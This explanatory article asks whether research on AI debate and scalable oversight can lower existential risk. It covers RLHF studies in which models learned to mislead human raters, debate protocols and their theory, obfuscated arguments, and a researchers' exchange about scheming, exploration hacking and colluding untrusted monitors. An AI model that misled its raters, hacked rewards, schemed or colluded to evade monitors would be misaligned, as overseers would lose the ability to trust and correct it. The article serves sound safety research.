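# Whether research on debate and scalable oversight can reduce existential risk from AI

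## Debate, scalable oversight and the danger they are meant to reduce

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on supervising AI systems when they do work that their human overseers cannot reliably check unaided. Debate is its best-studied method. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less able AI model, picks the winner. Developers can use the verdict as a training signal, a score or label that determines which of a model's behaviours training strengthens or weakens. Proponents hope that hearing both sides will keep this signal accurate once models know more than the people who train them, and that an accurate signal will lower the chance of an AI catastrophe. Researchers dispute both claims.

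### How human feedback trains a model

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Developers then train it to behave usefully, and their standard technique has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate some of the model's outputs. Because people can't judge every output, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgments. The language model then answers many questions, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more common.

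The truth of an answer affects this loop only through the raters' judgments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things: the correctness that developers want, which experts with unlimited time could establish; the rating that a hurried person gives; and the reward model's imitation of that rating. Training raises the reward model's score, which improves correctness only to the extent that raters can recognise a correct answer. Where they cannot, a confident tone or a plausible quotation raises the score as much as being right does, and may be easier to produce on a hard question.

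*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists limited time, lapses of attention and bias among the causes of rater error, and adds that different raters can make the same mistake. Random errors are harmless because they average out over many ratings. Extra judging does not remove systematic errors, which judges make predictably, and training steers a model towards them because they earn reward every time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call a model's exploitation of such biases "judge hacking".

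### The 2024 study of misled raters

Wen and colleagues measured how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to fool people, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program. For each task, they further trained a small open model with RLHF. They ran the reading task once with a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments and once with a general reward model built from public preference ratings. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how the human evaluators checked code.

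The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers in three minutes each and 10 students to judge the programs in ten minutes each, on 250 questions per task. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. Their approval rose in all three set-ups while actual correctness barely moved. The clearest measure is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right:

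| Set-up | Rise in overall approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent as much time on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so carelessness does not explain the change. The trained models' outputs contained more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for false answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

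The result became a standard citation for the failure of human feedback, but it is weaker than it looks. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and argue that major bugs may account for much of the effect. According to their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, so the model could not have found the right answer to most questions. The reward models never saw the story at all. Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version with the general reward, using full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and correctness rose along with the reward. When they put the cuts back, correctness was lower, but it still did not fall during training as it had in the original. They did not repeat the human study or re-run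 the other two set-ups.

In their reply, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long texts is common practice outside the richest laboratories, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates a rater who has no time to read it. The second point has some force, because people worry that raters of future systems will be unable to check the source. But a model that cannot see the story either has no honest way to earn its reward, which makes this an odd test of whether training makes models dishonest. The human figures measure how these particular models affected these evaluators, not how often a well-run RLHF pipeline would have the same effect. Even the critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that production systems trained on user feedback have already misled people.

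### Where the idea of scalable oversight came from

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices. The designers would like to reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. The user is able to judge the work but doesn't have time to do so for every training run, so the designers rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt on the floor. The robot can then earn its reward by hiding the mess under the rug. One suggested remedy is to show the robot its real reward on a small share of occasions and let it learn which of the quick signs predict that reward.

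Two years later, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described a harder problem in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Some tasks are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, and no single person can take in enough to judge the work, however long they look. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to judge such work. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave the newer sense of "scalable oversight" its usual definition, the supervision of systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires.

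Both senses remain in use. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), for example, uses the 2016 meaning and treats oversight as a question of what good supervision costs. The distinction matters when assessing whether the work can reduce existential risk. Cheaper supervision is useful to every company that trains models, but the argument that oversight research can prevent catastrophe depends on supervision that still works across a large capability gap, when the overseen system is much more capable than its judge.

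### How a debate runs

Irving and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a question about where to go on vacation. Two debaters, which can be copies of the same model, each give an answer. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge thinks of warm weather and leans towards Bali. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not considered, and the judge leans towards Alaska instead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to this, the judge rules for Bob.

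The verdict then determines the reward. The game is zero-sum, so whatever Bob gains Alice loses, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to play like Bob and less likely to play like Alice. Over many rounds of this self-play, the debaters gradually improve and learn to find each other's weak points, much as programs have learned chess and Go by playing against themselves. As in RLHF, a network trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of the debates. After training, a user can ask the model a question and take its opening answer without any debate, because the training was meant to make honest opening answers win.

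Each debater in this example follows the single line of argument that it expects to win, and concedes if it switches to Hawaii halfway through. The judge therefore never sees a full comparison of Alaska and Bali, and beaches, prices and summer temperatures do not come up. Irving and colleagues compare this to a novice watching two masters play Go. The novice could not have chosen any of the moves but can count the score at the end, and the result is evidence about which opening was better.

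"AI Safety via Debate" depends on its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper supports this claim with an analogy to complexity theory and says that whether it holds in any particular setting must be tested by experiment. One known threat to the claim is the obfuscated argument, a false argument made of so many plausible steps that neither the honest debater nor the judge can find the flawed one.

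Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer before the judge. Researchers typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, where a single model also makes its case to a rater with nobody to contradict it. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the opponent has contributed something beyond the help that any knowledgeable adviser would give.

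### Other methods of scalable oversight

In iterated amplification, a method from Christiano and colleagues, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the more capable model.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on easier tasks help a person evaluate the next model. For example, someone grading a machine-written novel would have assistants to summarise the plot and trace the development of the characters.

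AI critics are models that point out faults in other models' work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained such critics at OpenAI. People preferred the critics' comments on faulty code to human comments in 63% of cases, though the critics also reported bugs that did not exist.

Another approach, weak-to-strong generalization, trains a strong model on labels from a weaker one, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). The approach works if the strong model learns the intended task without copying the weaker model's mistakes.

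It is hard to tell from outside how much of this has reached everyday practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. The OpenAI critic models came close to production use, since they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless.

### The danger

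Existential risk from AI here means the chance that AI leads to human extinction or to a permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. A fraud or an industrial accident, however bad, counts only if it leads to one of these. Scalable oversight addresses the risk that capable systems act against their developers' intentions. Better supervision of an AI system would do little to stop people from deliberately using an obedient one to cause such a catastrophe.

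The early papers differ in how much they emphasise this danger. Amodei and colleagues preferred to discuss accidents without invoking extreme scenarios, which they thought led to needless speculation. Christiano and colleagues openly warned that a system trained to maximise the satisfaction users report may keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings, and that at a large scale this could end in systemic crashes.

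The robot hides the mess because its training rewarded the wrong behaviour, and a better judge would have taught it something else. A different failure can occur even when every reward is right. Suppose developers reward a model only for programs that really are correct. The model might end up with the goal of writing correct programs, or it might have some unrelated goal and write correct programs because that gets it through training. In both cases it produces the same programs and receives the same rewards, so the rewards don't favour either goal. Researchers often call the faulty reward a problem of outer alignment and the unintended goal a problem of inner alignment.

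Debate bears most directly on the faulty reward. Theoretical work has had the same focus. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight has studied how to certify answers but ignored how to make sure that a model learns the right function. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even within a debate, several honest arguments may lead to the correct verdict, and a debater can choose among them to serve some other purpose.

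The most worrying form of the unintended goal is scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training and testing so that it can pursue other goals later. A related worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids showing certain behaviour or abilities during training so that the judge has nothing to score and training can't reward or correct them.

How much such failures matter depends on how much damage a single error can do. Leike and colleagues note that a system that picks music has fewer ways to cause damage than one that cleans a room. In a low-stakes setting, no single error is catastrophic, so overseers can find errors and train them away in time, and a training signal that is right on average may be enough. In a high-stakes setting, one error can do irreversible damage. A system that runs a power grid might behave well a million times and then cause a disaster, and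 a schemer would have a strong reason to wait for the chance to cause one. To justify using a system in such a setting, a developer would want a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each premise. Carro and colleagues mention a 2025 sketch of a safety case that relies on debate.

Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work of researching how to make AI safe, does not fit neatly into either setting. A single flawed paper harms nobody, and a colleague may catch the mistake later, but errors from a long run of subtly flawed papers could end up in the design of a system that nobody can correct.

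## State how the research would lower the risk

For research on debate to prevent a catastrophe, some company has to use the method on a system capable enough to be dangerous, and the method has to change something that would otherwise have gone wrong. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with weak language models as judges of stronger ones. In July 2024, under the forum post announcing the paper, the alignment researcher Joe Collman asked for a plausible story in which debate reduces existential risk. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, defended the research.

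Their exchange and related writing suggest five ways the research could lower risk. These rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken another.

### Better training signals

If a judge can tell good work from bad, training will stop rewarding dangerous behaviour such as misleading the raters. In an informal answer that Zach Stein-Perlman posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Shah explained how debate would supply the reward. The model produces two outputs for a task, such as two reports or two actions by an AI agent, and two debaters argue over which is better. The winning debater gets a reward of +1 and the losing one −1. Developers then treat the winning output as the preferred one and train the model on the pair, much as in RLHF, so a single verdict trains the model both to debate and to do the task.

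Shah aims to "provide a reward signal that the AI cannot hack". Hacking here means exploiting a flaw in the scoring, as the cleaning robot does. He hopes debate would make this less common and would probably make scheming less likely too.

This works only if the honest debater can win in front of a weaker judge, even against obfuscated arguments. The rules aim to make honesty the winning strategy even for debaters that don't care about the truth, but the judge must care about it and must not make systematic errors on the questions that matter. Training also has to find the honest arguments, which exploration hacking could prevent. Finally, the model has to behave well in situations unlike its training, and Shah grants that it may not. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists similar conditions. It adds that even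 correct rewards may be enough only in low-stakes settings, and only if training continues while the system is in use.

### Trustworthy alignment research by AI

Debate could lower the risk even if it stops working at some level of capability. If it keeps AI systems honest until they can do alignment research themselves, those systems could find better methods for their successors. Shah told Collman that he usually thinks about scaling debate to the point of human obsolescence, when AI systems can replace people at this work, rather than to superintelligence. He also finds it plausible that debate would scale further if powerful AI systems eventually became the judges.

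For this to work, AI systems must be able to greatly speed up alignment research while they are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Collman doubts they can. He does not expect such systems to speed up the most important alignment research more than tenfold, so he expects strong pressure to keep making them more capable.

The route also needs judges who can recognise a subtly flawed paper in a field where experts disagree about what good work looks like. A judge who can tell whether a program has a bug may not be able to tell whether an alignment method would work on a system nobody has built yet. UK AISI says that people who understand alignment better will be better at evaluating the solutions that AI systems propose, a benefit that does not depend on overseeing every paper.

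### Catching bad outputs during use

Developers can also use the debaters after training. Shah suggests running a new debate about any action that looks especially suspicious. Suppose an AI agent tries to change who has access to a company's servers. One debater would argue that the change is dangerous, the other would argue that it is routine, and a person would decide. OpenAI's critic models already do a simpler version of this, without an opposing debater.

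To prevent irreversible damage, the debate has to finish before the action does. Debating every action would take a lot of compute, so a less demanding check has to pick out the suspicious ones first. The debaters must also be willing to expose each other, as a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post, probably Buck Shlegeris, pointed out. The comment mentions "what I usually call untrusted monitoring", a term from Shlegeris's work on containing AI systems that may be scheming. It means using a model that may itself be dangerous to watch another, and the two might collude. The zero-sum reward gives debaters a reason to expose each other during training, but a scheming debater might still accept a loss if its silence allowed a plan that both debaters favour to go ahead.

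Shah and the commenter also disagreed about whether debate would produce better monitors. Shah expects debate to improve models at tasks for which developers have no answer key, including monitoring. The commenter replied that real dangerous actions are rare, so developers have to invent examples to train a monitor on, and they already know the correct label for each one.

Shah proposed two ways around this problem but offered no results for either. Developers could use debate to train a model that reasons well in general, then instruct it to act as a monitor. Such a model may be less likely to rely on quirks of the invented examples. Or they could use debates to label the examples. Some actions that developers meant to be dangerous turn out to be harmless, and correcting those labels would reduce false alarms.

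### Confidence from theory

Tests only show how a system behaves in the cases that testers try, and a scheming model would behave well in those. Theory might give developers a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on testing the right case. If honesty is the best strategy in the debate game, and training drives a model to the best strategy, then a fully trained model should be honest in nearly all cases. UK AISI calls this kind of argument an "asymptotic guarantee".

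Only part of the argument can be ready before training starts. A mathematician can prove which strategy is best, but developers need evidence from the training run that the model has reached it. The theorem also has to hold for real debaters, who have limited computing power, and for real judges, who make mistakes. And the model has to keep playing the same strategy once people start to use it.

UK AISI does not think anyone can currently make a strong argument of this kind. It suggests adding independent evidence, such as tests designed to elicit misbehavior and studies of the model's inner workings, so that a flaw in one argument would not necessarily invalidate the whole case. Even an incomplete argument helps researchers identify which premises still lack support. UK AISI has built one of its research agendas around such gaps.

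### Learning from failure

Research on debate could help even if debate does not work. If able people spend years on it and still cannot say when it is safe to use, that is evidence that alignment is hard, which might make governments or companies more cautious. Collman told Shah that looking for a principled case for debate and failing to find one would be useful, at least to the researchers themselves.

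He expects to learn more from approaches that make worst-case assumptions about the AI system. His examples are the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and "Guaranteed Safe AI", a family of proposals for proving that a system meets a formal specification of safety. He thinks research on scalable oversight will uncover fewer and less fundamental problems, and that fixing these will produce systems that look safe but are not.

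Failed research can lower the risk only if researchers recognise and report the failure and the people in charge slow down in response. They might instead patch that fault and carry on, which Collman himself worries about. Shah doubts that they would slow down much. He said in 2024 that if all work on building safe AI stopped, he would expect very little effect on how fast the world develops more capable systems. He put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research below 5%.

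This route also partly conflicts with the hope for better training signals, because if debate removes the visible failures of training, people lose some of the evidence that would have alarmed them.

### Collman's objection and Shah's reply

Collman objects that debate research misses the failures that matter most, such as scheming, and that nobody can say when debate would fail catastrophically. He knows of no research likely to show developers at what point the method would stop being safe. He therefore expects the field to arrive first at an approach that seems to work and then fails catastrophically, rather than at one that works. He thinks learning how and when debate fails would be valuable, but showing that some version of it scores higher on a benchmark probably would not be.

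Shah replied that this reasoning would count against alignment work in general, since some dangerous failures will always remain. He argued that if catastrophe is possible but not certain, removing some of the failures lowers the total risk. Anyone who thinks the overall effect is harmful then has to explain what outweighs this gain, for instance by showing that the work would make developers overconfident.

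How much the research lowers the risk depends on how large the other risks are. Suppose, using invented figures, that faulty training signals would cause a catastrophe with probability 20%, and that everything else would do so, independently, with probability 30%. The chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, and perfect training signals would raise it to 70%. If everything else would instead cause a catastrophe with probability 95%, perfect training signals would raise the chance only from 4% to 5%. Shah is right that the risk falls in both cases, provided that nobody responds by taking more risks. But the gain is 14 percentage points in the first case and one in the second, and Collman's view is closer to the second.

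Collman thinks that some existentially dangerous failures will remain after any realistic amount of technical work in the time available, and that survival will take an impressive degree of international coordination. If there were 25 years to get things right, he would be keen on most hands-on technical work, including debate. He guessed there was perhaps a 25% chance that a low-risk way to use AI assistants to solve alignment exists without a huge slowdown, and he hesitated to give even a 10% chance that people would find and follow it. He conceded that methods like debate might prevent an early catastrophe and so leave time to change strategy.

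Shah agreed that if humanity is lost without huge coordination, no matter what researchers do, then a lot of technical work, including debate, looks harmful because it weakens the will to coordinate. He does not share that assumption. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how much any technical work can change the outcome, and experiments on debate will not settle that.

Experiments can provide more evidence on whether debate can work against schemers. Another forum user argued that a schemer has to argue as convincingly as it can on most questions, because training would remove any other behaviour, unless the schemer manages exploration hacking. Debate might then be adequate in low-stakes settings against schemers slightly smarter than people. The same user suggested testing when oversight breaks down by training models to sabotage research in fields that resemble alignment and seeing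 whether the overseers' countermeasures work. This would partly meet Collman's demand for research on catastrophic failure, but the tests would use current models, and his concern extends to more capable ones.

### Why a good reward signal matters

The commenter who raised the danger of collusion also asked why anyone should want good reward signals, and distinguished between reasons that people often conflate.

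One reason is that a bad training signal may teach a model something that carries over to other situations. A model that learns to fool its raters on one task might become a schemer, or might start planning ahead to secure rewards on later tasks. The commenter agreed that bad signals make serious misalignment more likely but did not expect the effect to be overwhelmingly strong. Shah was less sure and thought it could be large. Neither cited a measurement, so judging the size of the effect would require experiments that compare models trained on good and bad signals.

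Another reason for this research is that a model might exploit a flawed signal on the tasks it was trained for, with catastrophic results. People worried about existential risk have long discussed this, but the commenter doubted that it was so important, because earlier, weaker models would have exploited flawed signals too, with bad but not catastrophic results, and people would have noticed the problem. Shah agreed that such a catastrophe would not come as a surprise and said he was less worried about it, "though not unworried". He did not expect scheming to come as a surprise either, though he thought a surprise was somewhat more likely there.

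The argument from early warnings is convincing where the damage is easy to see. If a flawed training signal teaches a trading system to take hidden risks, somebody eventually loses money. The argument is weaker for the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for, such as alignment research, where errors can stay hidden for a long time. Noticing a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. Companies have released models that were plainly prone to reward hacking.

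The remaining reason is that a model trained on a flawed signal is less useful than it could have been. The commenter considered this the most important way scalable oversight research could make a difference. Greater usefulness doesn't in itself make a model safer, so this matters for existential risk mainly if the extra usefulness goes into safety work, especially alignment research that people find hard to check. If the commenter is right, the case for debate depends more on getting good research out of AI systems than on preventing bad behaviour in training.

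Shah generally liked the usefulness argument and gave further reasons for it. If better training makes a small model as competent as a larger one, developers can use the small one, which he thinks is less likely to scheme. More competent models may also make better monitors. But usefulness helps everyone who builds AI, including those who use it to build more powerful systems. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research*, a sceptical forum post, raises the question of whether the field is closer to capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. It also argues that nobody should be aiming to build an "AI CEO", a common example in the field of a system whose decisions no human could evaluate.

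Shah also suggested why he and the commenter disagree. He is more easily excited by techniques that have a broad argument in their favour but no very compelling use yet, because he expects people to find better uses than those already thought of. He suspected that the commenter was more sceptical of this and preferred techniques with a few very compelling uses. Shah describes debate as a technique of the broad kind, so a funder's view of it will depend partly on which kind the funder prefers.

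### What each route requires

| Route | What must be true | Where the evidence is assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Better training signals | Honest debaters can beat dishonest ones before a weaker judge; judges make few systematic errors; training finds the honest arguments; correct rewards lead to good behaviour in new situations | Check whether the rules of debate favour the truth; Check what the experiments show; Check whether a correct training signal gives a safe system |
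| Trustworthy alignment research by AI | AI systems greatly speed up alignment research before they can cause a catastrophe; judges can spot plausible but flawed research | Check whether overseeing the first AI alignment researchers is enough |
| Catching bad outputs during use | Critics find real faults; checks come before irreversible damage; debaters do not collude | Check what the experiments show; Check whether a correct training signal gives a safe system |
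| Confidence from theory | The theorems hold for real debaters and judges; training reaches the best strategy and the model keeps to it in use | Check whether the rules of debate favour the truth; Check whether a correct training signal gives a safe system |
| Learning from failure | Researchers recognise and report failures; companies or governments respond with caution | Ask whether the work would happen anyway and whether it does harm |
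| All five | Extra research changes what developers or governments do, and the benefit exceeds any harm | Ask whether the work would happen anyway and whether it does harm; Estimate the value and list the evidence that would change it |

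## Check whether the rules of debate favour the truth

Debate can provide a good training signal only if honesty helps a debater win when the judge is weaker than the debaters. Theorists study this by modelling the debaters and the judge as computer programs and asking which questions the judge can settle correctly. Their results depend on how much computing power they give the debaters and how they represent human judgement.

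### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues proved that a weak judge that watches a perfectly played debate can settle questions it could neither answer nor check alone. They stated this result exactly using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of that length. Theorists treat this as the rough boundary of what is feasible.

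A judge limited to polynomial time can answer the questions in a class called P unaided. With an adviser who proposes solutions, the judge can also settle the questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find, as with a very large sudoku. Debate adds an opponent. Call the question q and the judge's program H. In a debate of two statements, Alice chooses a statement x to make the judge say yes, and Bob chooses a reply y to make it say no. Alice can be sure of winning exactly when

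∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = yes,

which means that there is a statement x that no reply y can defeat. Each further exchange adds another "there is a statement such that, for every reply". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind cover exactly the class PSPACE. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. The theorem follows directly: for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

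Counting primes shows how little work the judge has to do. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice claims there are 173. She must also say how many are below 512 and how many are above it, and her two counts must add up to 173. The true counts are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after ten halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge has only done some addition and tested that number. For primes of up to 100 binary digits, the debate would take 100 halvings, while checking every number would take about 10³⁰ tests.

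### What optimal play hides

To win the argument about primes, Bob has to know which half Alice has miscounted. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so he can find out, but no real debater has that power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest problems in NP, let alone PSPACE, and that its advantage over people will come more from facts it has learned about the world.

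Optimal play also requires training to find the best strategy and stay there. In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues describe how training could drift away from it. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they never meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Real debaters will at best play nearly optimally. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would sometimes miss an argument but not set out to mislead, though they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

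The judge in the theorem is just as idealised. It is a program chosen to suit the problem, and it never makes a mistake, whereas developers have to use the judges they can hire or train.

Debate also has difficulty with chance. Suppose Alice forecasts a company's sales over five years, and every month in her forecast is mildly lucky. Bob can't attack any single month as implausible, even though 60 lucky months in a row are extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues left open the problem of finding a practical protocol for such cases.

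### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, reported on debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For instance, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous term and choose its meaning only after hearing the reply. Cross-examination prevents this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater that hasn't seen the later argument. But they found that dishonest debaters can often build obfuscated arguments. According to the summary in BlueDot Narrated's audio version of the post, they had no fix for this and thought it might limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

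Suppose Alice defends a false theorem with a proof of 100 steps. Every step looks plausible, one is wrong, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob may have good evidence that the theorem is false, but he can win only by pointing to a bad step, so he has to guess. If the judge checks one step at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 1 in 100, so Alice wins 99 debates out of 100. An honest debater with a sound proof would win all 100, so honesty still has a slight advantage, but training would need a very large number of debates to detect it. If each step rests on 100 smaller steps and the debate continues down to those, the chance of finding the flaw falls to 1 in 10,000. In general, if Alice splits each claim into q parts and the debate lasts d rounds, the chance is 1 in qᵈ.

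Prime numbers provide a real example of this. A fast test can show that the product of two very large primes is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run the test, so they know that at least one range contains a factor, but not which one. Bob picks a range, Alice divides it again, and they continue until they reach a single number, which almost certainly isn't a factor. The judge checks that number and rules for Alice.

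The judge can't solve this problem by distrusting every long argument, because many true claims have no short argument. When Alice is honest and gives a sound 100-step proof, the judge can't tell it from the false one.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge need to do only a feasible amount of work. The paper represents human judgement as a black box, which answers any question without showing how it reached the answer. Some well-known theorems about checking a single powerful adviser's work fail when the computation depends on such a box. The paper recovers a guarantee by making two advisers compete.

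In outline, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob works through the same steps and points to the first one where his result differs from hers. A person then judges only that step. For a computation that takes T steps and S units of memory, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps and the judge on the order of S log T. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. For example, a rater checking a contract drafted by a model would see a few sentences of it, whatever its length.

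The guarantee holds even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation fails because Bob can assess every step of the written argument.

A second version of the protocol allows for judges who do not always give the same answer. At each step, Alice states the probability that the answer is yes. Each debater then contributes a random number, and the two numbers together decide the outcome, so neither debater can control it. Bob can stop the debate to challenge any of Alice's probabilities. The judge then samples human verdicts on that step and compares their average with the probability Alice gave.

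This version requires that small shifts in human judgement have a limited effect on the final answer. K is the largest effect per unit of shift. With K = 1, the protocol needs a fixed number of human verdicts on the challenged step, but the published constants imply that this number is at least eight million. Theorists choose such constants to simplify proofs, so a practical version might need far fewer verdicts, and a network trained to predict human verdicts could supply most of them.

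The greater limitation is that debaters must write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be short in terms an AI system can judge but far too long to write in terms a person can judge. A programmer may see at a glance that a function is safe, but showing a novice why could require explaining the language, the libraries and the operating system. Debaters could avoid this by expanding only the disputed parts, but that is the same recursion that makes obfuscated arguments possible.

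### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the recursion but gave the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into parts. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each part is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his probability that the correct answer is yes.
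2. Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to all the combinations in which they could be true or false.
3. A random draw from Bob's probabilities decides, for scoring purposes only, which subclaims count as true. A fixed rule works out what follows for the main claim. If the result does not fit the probability Bob gave earlier, Alice can score by saying whether that probability was too high or too low. She loses points if she gets the direction wrong.
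4. Alice picks the subclaim where she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that subclaim as the main claim.
5. After a set number of rounds, a person judges the remaining claim, and the verdict takes the place of the random draw.

The stakes rise each round, so once Bob has to tell the truth or face the human judge, an honest Alice gains more than she lost to his earlier lies.

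In the false proof, Bob can say that exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one, so he gives every step a 99% chance of being correct. To score, Alice must pick a step and show that his probability for it is wrong. Since she can't find the flaw either, she will nearly always pick a sound step, where Bob is off by only one percentage point, and score almost nothing.

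But Bob can say the same about a sound proof. Alice then knows that all 100 steps are right, but Bob is again off by one point on whichever step she picks, so she earns as little as she did for the false proof. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so the guarantee for honest provers covers only arguments that don't depend on every part being right.

The paper calls this condition stability. Suppose the answer to each subclaim is wrong with a probability of at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the answer to the main claim then changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, for every ε and however the errors are related. A majority of studies is stable evidence. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For the 100-step proof, a 1% probability of error per step can be enough to make the whole proof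 certain to be wrong, so ρ is 100. Repeatedly splitting the proof in half does not help, because each split has a ρ of 2 and seven splits multiply to 128.

If stable arguments exist and an honest Alice can answer every subclaim in them, she earns at least a known minimum, whatever Bob does. For any strategy a dishonest Alice uses, there is also a Bob with not too much more computing power who keeps her average reward close to what her correct answers deserve. This second guarantee doesn't depend on stability. Unstable arguments make a good Bob reject some true claims, but not accept false ones. Developers could also check Alice's average reward to see whether training has worked.

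The proof shows that a suitable Bob of moderate size exists, but not that training will find him. If training produces a worse Bob, Alice's high reward no longer shows that she is honest. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the truth, which would take exponential computing power to obtain, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the procedure "cannot be run". The size of the Bob in the proof also grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. Ten subclaims multiply it by over a billion, so Alice can use only a few at a time.

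The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. When Alice settles on the best strategy she can find and Bob responds as well as possible, she answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly, but any particular answer could be wrong. That may be enough for a training signal in a low-stakes setting. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error and are now co-authors of the paper, whose current version dates from July 2026.

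### Worst-case guarantees

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for each individual question, with a simpler protocol. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the debate moves on to it. A person judges the claim that remains at the end.

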